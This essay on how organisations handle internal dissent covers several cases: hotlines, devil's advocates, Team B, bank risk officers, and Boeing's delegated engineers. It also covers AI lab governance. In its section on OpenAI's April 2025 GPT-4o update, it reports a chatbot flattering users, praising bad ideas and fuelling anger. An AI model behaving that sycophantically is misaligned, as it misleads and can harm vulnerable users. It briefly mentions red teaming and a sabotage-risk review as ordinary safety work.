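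Stubben and Welch found that companies with more active internal whistleblowing hotlines tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements afterwards. They measured activity by the number of reports, the detail in them and how often managers followed them up, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. An increase of one standard deviation in activity was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less paid in settlements in the following year. Over three years, the reductions were 6.9% and 20.4%. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* adds that companies with more reports also paid fewer government fines. Employees of companies with active hotlines were no more likely to complain to regulators.

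The effect on lawsuits is small. A company that would otherwise have 25 pending lawsuits would have 24. The hotline may not be the cause, because companies with active hotlines were also older, more profitable and better governed. Such companies may avoid lawsuits for many other reasons, and they can afford both a good hotline and good lawyers. Companies that showed signs of manipulating their earnings used their hotlines less, perhaps because the hotline prevented manipulation, but just as possibly because dishonest managers didn't want reports. Stubben and Welch reply that the most obvious bias runs the other way, since a company with worse problems should have both more reports and more lawsuits. That is a good argument against the idea that reports are a bad sign, but it doesn't rule out that good management causes both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

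Some hotlines exist mostly for show. Soltes's *The Difficulty of Being Good* quotes a lawyer who said that many employers create them to protect themselves from liability and never follow up. In 2016, two employees at MiMedx, a medical company, reported that it was booking sales improperly. The company denied it and sued them, but a long internal investigation later found misconduct.

A report of theft is also easier to act on than a dissent about risk. Once an investigator confirms that someone stole money, few people in the company will defend the theft. When a safety researcher says a model needs another month of tests, the managers may accept every fact and still want to launch. For that kind of objection, the NRC's panels and NASA's technical authorities are better examples for a lab to follow than a hotline. But one lesson from the hotlines probably still applies. If a lab's board receives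 no objections for a year, it shouldn't take this as good news until it has found out whether staff know how to object and what happened to the last person who did.

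## Does appointing a critic work as well as having a real one?

If nobody in a lab objects to a launch, the chief executive can appoint someone to argue against it. Experiments suggest that an appointed critic is better than none, but that people think harder when the critic sincerely disagrees. Managers like the idea of appointing one because it seems to offer the benefits of dissent without the bad feeling. The Catholic Church gave this job to an official known as the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood from 1587 until the Church dropped the traditional role in 1983.

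### Appointed critics compared with none

In the 1980s, management researchers tested two ways of building disagreement into a group's work. In devil's advocacy, a critic challenges the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also defends a rival plan. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with ordinary consensus in a 1986 experiment on strategic decisions. Groups that used either method made better recommendations than the consensus groups and relied on better assumptions, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision.

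In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (1989), two of the same researchers, Schweiger and Sandberg, looked for the reason by comparing each group's recommendations with those of its own members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or structured debate made significantly better recommendations than their average member. The researchers concluded that both methods made better use of what individual members could contribute.

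It is unclear whether structured debate or devil's advocacy works better. In the 1986 experiment, structured debate produced better assumptions. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found the reverse in 25 groups working on a complex planning task, though the groups with a devil's advocate took longer to finish their plans.

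Devil's advocacy generally does well in reviews of the research. Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier studies in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart, found that individuals who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who didn't. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) reviewed research on techniques that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use, and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. But a third of the 80 analysts he surveyed at one agency said they never used any of the techniques.

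Strategy problems like those in the 1986 experiment rarely have a known right answer, so a "better" recommendation is one that graders liked more. A group that has spent an hour criticising a plan will probably write a more thorough answer, which graders may reward even if the group's choice is no better.

### The same words from someone who means them

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that a role-player could have the same effect as a real dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments that tested this. In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much to award for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. The options ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and every participant favoured less than $150,000.

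The messages participants received actually came from a script. Some participants saw all three of the others agree with them, while the rest saw one person argue for a high award. Those who faced an opponent all read the same arguments, but some believed the person meant them, while others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the position they already held. An appointed critic may therefore leave a group more convinced of its original view.

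Nemeth, Brown and Rogers published the second experiment in 2001. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed in prepared objections. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of the argument, or known to match it. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to suggest more solutions afterwards, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate who openly believed the argument did no better than the other two devil's advocates, so assigning the role seems to have removed the benefit.

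These two experiments counted thoughts and solutions but didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. A launch committee has to answer one question correctly, and having more ideas may not help. Both kinds of critic also had the same lines to deliver, which removed the main advantage an appointed critic could have. With two weeks and access to the test results, an appointed critic might find a fault that nobody else had looked for.

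Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, came closer to real decisions by testing 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Members' confidence in their choice explained much of the difference. But the experiment measured what information the groups wanted, not whether they chose well.

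A lab can't order its staff to disagree sincerely. In a hidden profile, where every reviewer has good reasons to favour the wrong option, the lab has no sincere dissenter to call on and can only appoint a critic or go without one. When someone has doubts, the chair should ask that person to explain them, without calling it devil's advocacy.

### Israel's devil's advocates

Israeli military intelligence misread Egypt's intentions before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. In 1974, on the recommendation of an official inquiry, it set up a department to check and contradict the assessments of other intelligence branches, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite turned out to be true". The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* notes that the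 department later shrank to a handful of staff.

In September 2023 most Israeli leaders believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the army's devil's advocate unit challenged this belief four times in the weeks before the October 7 attack, according to a Channel 12 report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. His notes of September 21 and 26 went to decision-makers in the army and the government. He also made his case at an annual strategy session on September 26 and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering.

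This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, although The Cipher Brief also mentions two papers he wrote in September. The unit's job is to disagree, so it has presumably predicted trouble at other times when none came. Its record would be easier to judge if the army published those predictions too.

The warning was also vague. A "confrontation" might have meant rocket fire, and the officer's reported argument was about diplomacy, with little about Hamas's military preparations, so a general who believed it all might still have prepared for the wrong kind of attack. Military investigators concluded in 2025 that Israel's main failure was not considering that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion, The Jerusalem Post reported. One official told journalists that the army "did not even imagine such a scenario", according to DW.

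A sincere dissenter had more specific evidence and fared no better. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email that "Sergeant V" of the signals intelligence unit 8200 sent to the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers shortly before the attack. The sergeant warned that Hamas's plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered the warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me". Swan (2026) reports in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* that in September 2026 the army dismissed a Gaza Division intelligence officer who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary".

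The head of the unit could speak to the leaders of military intelligence but seems to have had only a general argument, while the sergeant had details but wrote to people who didn't believe them. The case would have been much stronger if the critic's job had included collecting doubts from people like the sergeant, but it might still have failed. The Cipher Brief describes the belief that Hamas was deterred as an article of faith among policymakers and senior defence officials. Jones and Pinfold argue in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* that the intelligence agencies deferred to assumptions and priorities set by the Prime Minister's Office. A critic inside military intelligence could challenge its analysts but had little influence over politicians, who could read a note without acting on it.

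Official inquiries haven't settled how much the notes mattered. In November 2025, a military committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman named six main causes of the October 7 failure, led by intelligence, conceptual and operational failures (Israel Today, 2025). As of October 2026, Israelis were still waiting for a state commission of inquiry, and critics of the government feared that evidence would be lost because of the delay (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

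Leaders also have a sensible reason to discount a permanent critic. Suppose an attack comes in one month out of 20. If a unit warns every month, the chance of an attack after a warning is still 5%. If it warns before 80% of attacks but in only 20% of quiet months, a warning raises the chance to about 17%. A devil's advocate who must always object can therefore persuade people only with evidence.

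### Team B

American intelligence also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and the CIA's director, William Colby, wanted to build an automatic challenge into its analysis. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023), his staff tried a devil's advocate on a few occasions, then interviewed current and former intelligence managers, most of whom opposed making the role permanent. Some said the role would push the critic towards extreme positions, because everyone would know it was an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agency itself didn't believe. The managers most readily accepted the versions least likely to have any effect. Colby received a compromise proposal in February 1975, and Marchio found no record that he acted on it.

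The next attempt came from the president's advisory board on foreign intelligence, which wanted someone outside the CIA to produce competing estimates of Soviet strategic forces. Political opposition to détente, the easing of tension with the Soviet Union, was growing at the time. In 1976 the CIA's new director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the board's request. Government analysts formed the A teams, while Bush and a committee of the board chose outsiders for three B teams.

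The B teams on Soviet air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively with the analysts and attracted no publicity. The B team on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, is the one people remember as "Team B". Marchio describes its report as a lengthy polemic intended to discredit the analysts. Somebody promptly leaked it, and opponents of détente used it to support their case.

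Team B's report also overstated the Soviet threat. The historian Anne Cahn pointed out that it expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the Soviet Union had 235. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction called for critics who were "licensed to be troublesome", but said they shouldn't simply take a harder line, which it considered a flaw of Team B.

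The Israeli unit struggled to get anyone to act on its doubts, while Pipes's team had powerful supporters and a view that more evidence was unlikely to change. The subject probably mattered too, because two experts who disagree about a missile's accuracy can check the measurements, but almost any Soviet action could fit a theory of hostile intentions. A lab faces the same difference between asking whether a model can write a working cyberattack and asking whether it has a hidden goal of doing so.

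### Two meanings of "red team"

At AI labs, a red team usually attacks a model. People or other models try to make it give dangerous answers or break its rules, and frontier labs routinely do this before a release. In the armed forces and intelligence agencies, a red team may also attack the organisation's own plan. At a lab, this would mean asking whether the tests could have missed something, whether the safeguards will be ready on time, and whether the company should release the model at all.

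A lab can red team its models very well without red teaming its decisions at all. Suppose testers find 40 faults and engineers fix 38. Somebody then has to decide whether the last two matter, and without a critic of that decision, the people who want to launch may make it.

Anthropic comes closest to having such a critic. According to its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Frontier Red Team wrote the report on the model's dangerous abilities. A separate group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, gave feedback on that report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the model needed. Later in 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, along with the stress-testing team's review of the argument.

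The team does challenge the company's own reasoning, and publishing the review lets outsiders judge how hard it pushed. But the team examines the argument that a model is safe enough, which is narrower than whether to release it. Its members also work for the company they criticise, and neither document shows the team delaying a release.

OpenAI's red teams mainly attack models and the systems that contain them, although outside evaluators have begun to examine its safeguards from inside the company. The company's September 2026 proposal for structured safety documentation could make it easier to red-team its safety arguments as well, because a critic can go through a written argument and look for its weakest step.

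### What an appointed critic needs

The compromise that Colby never acted on is still a good starting point. Under that plan, a senior officer would serve as critic only on papers unusually important, controversial or dangerous to get wrong. The officer would work on the paper from start to finish, look for other people who disagreed, and help write a report to the director when a mistake could do very serious damage.

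A lab could appoint a critic in the same way for any model close to a danger threshold. The lab should do this when testing starts, because a critic who arrives in launch week can only comment on other people's summaries. The critic needs the raw results and permission to ask for another test. Collecting colleagues' doubts matters most, because the critic can then report objections that people actually hold instead of just playing a role. Nobody has tested whether this restores the effect that Nemeth found, but it would at least have given someone like Sergeant V a reader whose job was to take the warning seriously.

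The 1975 plan didn't require the director to answer. A lab's chief executive should have to meet the critic before the decision and reply in writing, stating which objections they reject and what evidence would change their mind. If the critic reports only to the chief executive, the board should get both the critic's written objections and the reply, because the chief executive may be the one with the mistaken assumption.

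Choosing the critic is harder. Someone who wants every launch stopped would repeat Team B's mistake, and someone whose next promotion depends on the launch won't push very hard. The critic must also be free to report that the plan is sound. After a dozen releases, the board can count how often the critic objected. If the critic never did, the board should ask who chose them, and if the critic objected every time, executives have probably stopped listening.

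## Does giving risk managers power over the business reduce losses?

An appointed critic can only argue, and executives can ignore the arguments. Many companies in risky industries therefore give their risk staff seniority, access to the board and sometimes the power to refuse approval. The best data on whether this helps come from banks, because listed banks publish details of how they manage risk and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 tested them all at once. Banks with more powerful risk managers had fewer bad loans in the crisis, although it is less clear that the risk managers were the reason.

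### Measuring a risk manager's power

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) used annual reports and shareholder documents to build a yearly index of the strength of risk management at 74 of the largest American bank holding companies. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five highest-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board committee overseeing risk met often and had members with banking experience.

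Pay is a crude but relevant measure of a risk officer's influence. When a trader whose bonus depends on taking risks argues with the risk officer, someone above them both has to decide whom to believe, and an officer who earns a tenth of what the trader earns is probably at a disadvantage. The index doesn't record whether the officer could block a trade, so it measures standing more than formal power.

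Companies with a high score in 2006 held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities that later collapsed. They also traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets, and a smaller share of their loans went bad in 2007 and 2008. Their stock did only slightly better in this early version of the study. The 2013 journal version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* found that high-scoring companies had better stock returns and operating results during the crisis.

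Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the companies from 2000 to 2008. One of their measures was tail risk, a company's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of days for the stock market. When a company's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 0.62 standard deviations lower. If tail risk roughly follows a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a company from the middle of the range to about the safest 27%. They also cite research by Keys and colleagues that found fewer defaults at mortgage lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

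### Did risk managers make banks safer, or did safe banks promote them?

A bank with cautious leaders might avoid risky securities and also pay its risk officer well. The effect of the leaders' existing caution would then be mistaken for an effect of the index. The opposite bias is also possible, because a bank that takes large risks may hire strong risk managers to cope with them, which would hide some of the benefit those managers bring.

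Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this by comparing each company with itself in other years, which rules out lasting differences between companies, such as a cautious culture, as the explanation. But a nervous new chief executive could still sell the mortgage securities and promote the risk officer in the same year. So they also predicted each company's current index from its risk and other characteristics at least three years earlier, and used the prediction in place of the actual index. A new chief executive couldn't have changed those earlier figures. Companies with stronger risk management still had lower risk.

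The method works only if, after the study's controls, those old numbers affect today's risk solely through the index. A bank that had a scare four years ago may also have become more careful in ways that neither the index nor the controls capture. The result is good evidence, but weaker than an experiment would provide.

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the crisis, required US bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used this as a natural experiment, since some banks already had both and others had to add them. It found no sign that the new committees and officers reduced risk.

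The two results are compatible. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it can choose someone with little standing and pay them poorly, and Ellul and Yerramilli would have given that bank a low score. But the natural experiment weakens the case that governments can make companies safer by requiring them to fill a post.

Who the risk officer reports to may also matter. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) measured the share returns and return on equity of up to 372 American banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual signs of good governance, such as independent directors, mostly made no difference. This comparison has the same weakness as the index,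 because a board that wants to hear from its risk officer is probably more careful anyway. If the reporting line does matter, a lab whose safety reviewers only advise the chief executive has the weaker arrangement.

### HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2004 Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the large British bank HBOS, warned the board that the bank's sales were growing faster than its controls could handle. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him later that year, and HBOS gave the top risk job to a sales executive who, according to Moore, had never worked as a risk manager. HBOS asked its auditor, KPMG, to investigate Moore's complaints, and KPMG largely sided with the bank. HBOS needed a government rescue in 2008.

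*An accident waiting to happen* (2013), the report on the collapse by Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, found that the central risk staff had low status compared with the divisions they were supposed to check, and that successive risk directors lacked expertise and independence. The division that lent to companies lost about £25 billion on bad loans between 2008 and 2011. Moore had mostly warned about the pressure to sell to ordinary customers, so following his advice might not have saved the bank. But risk staff who had doubts about corporate lending had seen what happened to him, which may have discouraged them from speaking up.

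Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, although American rules required a bank of its size to have one. Interest rates were rising quickly, and the bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. In March 2023 it sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and the bank failed.

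The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review of the failure that April. It found that when the bank's models showed too much risk from rising interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk. Senior executives' bonuses depended on short-term earnings and didn't take risk into account. The empty post can't explain the original mistake, because the bank had bought most of the bonds before the risk officer left. But a strong risk officer would have been the obvious person to object when managers changed the assumptions. The board left the job open for eight months, so it probably didn't miss having someone to object.

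### Boeing engineers who sign for the regulator

Some Boeing engineers can refuse to approve their own company's work, a power that bank risk officers usually lack. An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that its design meets the safety rules. The FAA doesn't have enough specialists to check everything, so it authorises some Boeing employees to check designs and sign approvals on its behalf. It keeps some decisions for itself and supervises the rest. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

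Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that Boeing's authorised engineers had failed several times to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In some cases, an engineer raised a concern inside Boeing, the company didn't adequately change the design, and the engineer never told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39% of the authorised engineers who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

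At the end of 2020, Congress barred companies from interfering with these engineers' work for the regulator and required the FAA to approve each engineer. It also ordered an independent review, for which 24 experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed more than 250 people. In February 2024 they reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of the authorised engineers in a way that made interference harder. Managers could still retaliate, however, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. The experts also found that what senior managers believed about the company's safety culture differed from what other employees described.

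Since then the FAA has partly loosened its supervision. It had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In May 2025 it extended Boeing's authority to approve designs by three years, and in September it let Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA can now check Boeing's work by comparing what its own inspectors find with what Boeing's staff find.

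Boeing's engineers had formal power, which the bank index doesn't measure, but they lacked the independence that it partly captures. An engineer can stop a design by refusing to sign, but that power means little if the managers waiting for the signature influence the engineer's pay rises. NASA's technical authorities are better protected because they have their own chain of command. A lab that gives a safety officer a veto would have to decide, before the officer first uses it, who sets their pay and who can dismiss them.

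### Three lines of defence

Banks commonly organise their risk work into three lines of defence, and Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies do the same. The first line is the research and product teams, which manage the risks of their own work. The second is a separate risk team that advises and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

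Suppose a product team tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon and finds that it can't. The risk team might object that the testers gave up after a few simple attempts, and ask for a specialist to spend a week trying. An internal auditor would check how the testing was done rather than judge the model. The auditor might look at the last ten releases, find that specialists got two days instead of a week on four of them, and tell the board.

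In a second 2023 paper, *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett argued that an audit team would give the board a more accurate view of the company's risks and give whistleblowers someone to approach. Such a team would be new for much of the industry, since most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored got no points for internal audit. Schuett acknowledged that auditors slow things down and cost money, that their work depends on having good people, and that there isn't much empirical evidence that they help.

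There is some evidence that the three lines can fail badly. The British commission that investigated HBOS, which had all three lines, concluded in a later report that the model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Each of the three groups could assume that another was dealing with a risk they shared, and the risk and audit staff often lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. A lab can create all the jobs in the model, but the people who hold them still need the standing that Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure.

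### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an agreement that contains parts of this structure. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee examine the auditor's reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The controls are supposed to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to give the staff who oversee this enough power to stop the model from breaking into other systems (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

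The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the administration announced no way of enforcing it.

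A company could meet all five deadlines and still score poorly on something like the bank index. Its risk team could be led by a junior manager, and its board committee could have met only once and might have members who know little about AI. None of the dated commitments gives the internal team the right to delay a release or protects its members' pay. Several of the companies already do some of what they promised, so the Accord will probably have its largest effect on the companies that had done the least.

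Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an external auditor or what independence requires. A firm could help design a lab's controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks. Her company sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the objection is sound. HBOS, for example, hired a firm it already paid to audit the bank to investigate its own head of risk.

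Bank auditors at least work alongside government supervisors who can demand documents and impose penalties. But risk managers worry that American regulators are starting to rely on banks' internal auditors for some of that supervision, which could compromise the auditors' independence (Xiao, 2026, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*). Under the Accord, an AI auditor who finds something serious reports it to the company paying for the audit. The Accord leaves open the possibility that Congress will later turn its steps into law.

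### What a veto might cost

People who build products often object that a strong risk team will block releases for no good reason, because it is blamed when a release goes wrong but gets no credit when one goes well. Suppose one release in 50 has a serious fault, and the risk team stops 80% of the faulty releases but also 10% of the sound ones. In 100 releases it would stop 1.6 faulty ones and 9.8 sound ones, or about six needless delays for each fault it catches. At those rates, a veto is worth having only if a faulty release does more than about six times as much harm as a needless delay.

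Banks don't seem to have given up much profit by having strong risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the shares of such banks earned more for the risk that investors took, although they had expected that these banks might miss profitable opportunities. The journal version of their paper also found that banks with stronger risk management earned a higher return on their assets from 1995 to 2010. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks that formally set limits on how much risk they would accept, found that these banks performed better afterwards.

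These results answer the objection only in part. The period from 1995 to 2010 includes the worst banking crisis in decades, when caution was especially profitable, and the same banks might have looked too cautious in a study that ended in 2006. Shareholders also bore much of the loss when a bank's risks went wrong, so preventing losses improved its profits. If an AI model helps a stranger attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so a veto that prevented the attack could appear in the lab's accounts only as a cost. Most of the risk officers in these studies also had influence rather than a veto, so we can't tell from this evidence how much a veto would slow down a bank, let alone a lab.

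The complaint about box-ticking has more support. The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank's board often treated its supervisors' warnings as a compliance exercise. The British commission described much of the work of risk and compliance staff at the banks it studied as "box-ticking". But in both countries the investigators were describing risk staff who were too weak to stop anything. People who can't change a decision can still fill in forms about it, and executives may be happy to let them. A strong veto could also produce paperwork, if product teams learned to write whatever got a signature. To check whether the veto was doing more than that, a board could ask its auditors to list the releases the safety team had delayed or changed in the past year, and what the team had found in each.

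## When staff at AI companies objected to a product, what happened?

Outsiders can't count the releases that safety staff have delayed or changed at frontier AI labs, but four disputes are documented well enough to show who objected and what happened next. Two of the products reached the public despite the objections, and the objectors got their way on the other two, at least for a while. In all four disputes, the company gave way only once people outside it were also pressuring it.

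### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had begun basing part of the model's training reward on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because people tend to like being agreed with, these ratings probably weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version praised bad ideas, reinforced users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

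Before OpenAI launches a new version of ChatGPT, experienced staff chat with it in what the company calls a "vibe check". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said one version felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

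OpenAI describes a weaker warning, saying that some testers felt the model was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the test results. The difference matters because managers would have known what to test for if they had been warned that the model flattered people, but could learn very little from hearing that it felt off.

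The evidence for launching looked much stronger. The model did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back the next day. OpenAI says it launched because users had liked the model. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names the person who made the final decision.

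But a good A/B test result can't rule out flattery, because people like flattery. Suppose one update in ten flatters users too much, and those updates do well in 90% of A/B tests, while other updates do well in 60%. A good result then raises the chance that an update flatters too much from 10% to about 14%. OpenAI treated the user data as a reason to overrule its testers, but the data was, if anything, a slight reason to take their doubts more seriously.

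OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and users immediately complained about the flattery. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. It later called the launch "the wrong call". The testers were right about this version, but outsiders don't know how often the same team worried about versions that turned out to be fine.

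Restoring the previous version solved only part of the problem. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the version OpenAI restored included one of them. The company kept it because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update was available for less than a week, so it can't explain harm that continued through the spring and summer. Those cases support the broader worry about a chatbot that validates everything, which OpenAI staff had been discussing for some time.

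After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user data looks good. That gives testers much more influence, if managers keep the promise. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, and outside experts found it safer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that a further update produced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

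But the commercial pressure continued. In October Turley told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Testers who object to a popular but unhealthy version will still be disagreeing with colleagues who have to meet that goal.

### The plan for erotic chat

OpenAI's staff had argued about intimate chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company supplied its technology to Replika, an app in which many users fell in love with AI companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought supplying Replika was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be able to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika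 eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

Altman reopened the question on October 14, 2025, by announcing on X, without warning his employees, that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). A few hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of outside experts to help define healthy interactions with AI. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council's role was to advise and ask questions, so it had no power to block the company's decisions.

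All eight members of OpenAI's wellbeing council opposed its planned adult mode when the company briefed them in January 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the mode. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company had already told them it would go ahead despite their concerns. Employees raised other concerns, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and damage to users' real relationships.

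The objectors also had figures, unlike the testers of GPT-4o. OpenAI planned to keep minors out by estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and at one point its system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have let in about 12 million. A stricter system would have shut out more adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers had a separate problem, because models they trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

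Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, opposed the plan and also raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, telling her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called that allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

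The public record doesn't show which account is right. Many people at OpenAI opposed erotic chat, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Beiermeister lost her job because she opposed it. But her colleagues saw a senior critic leave and had no way to check the reason, which may have made some of them more careful about what they said.

OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in early 2026. In early March it postponed the launch but insisted the feature was still coming. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely, saying it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first.

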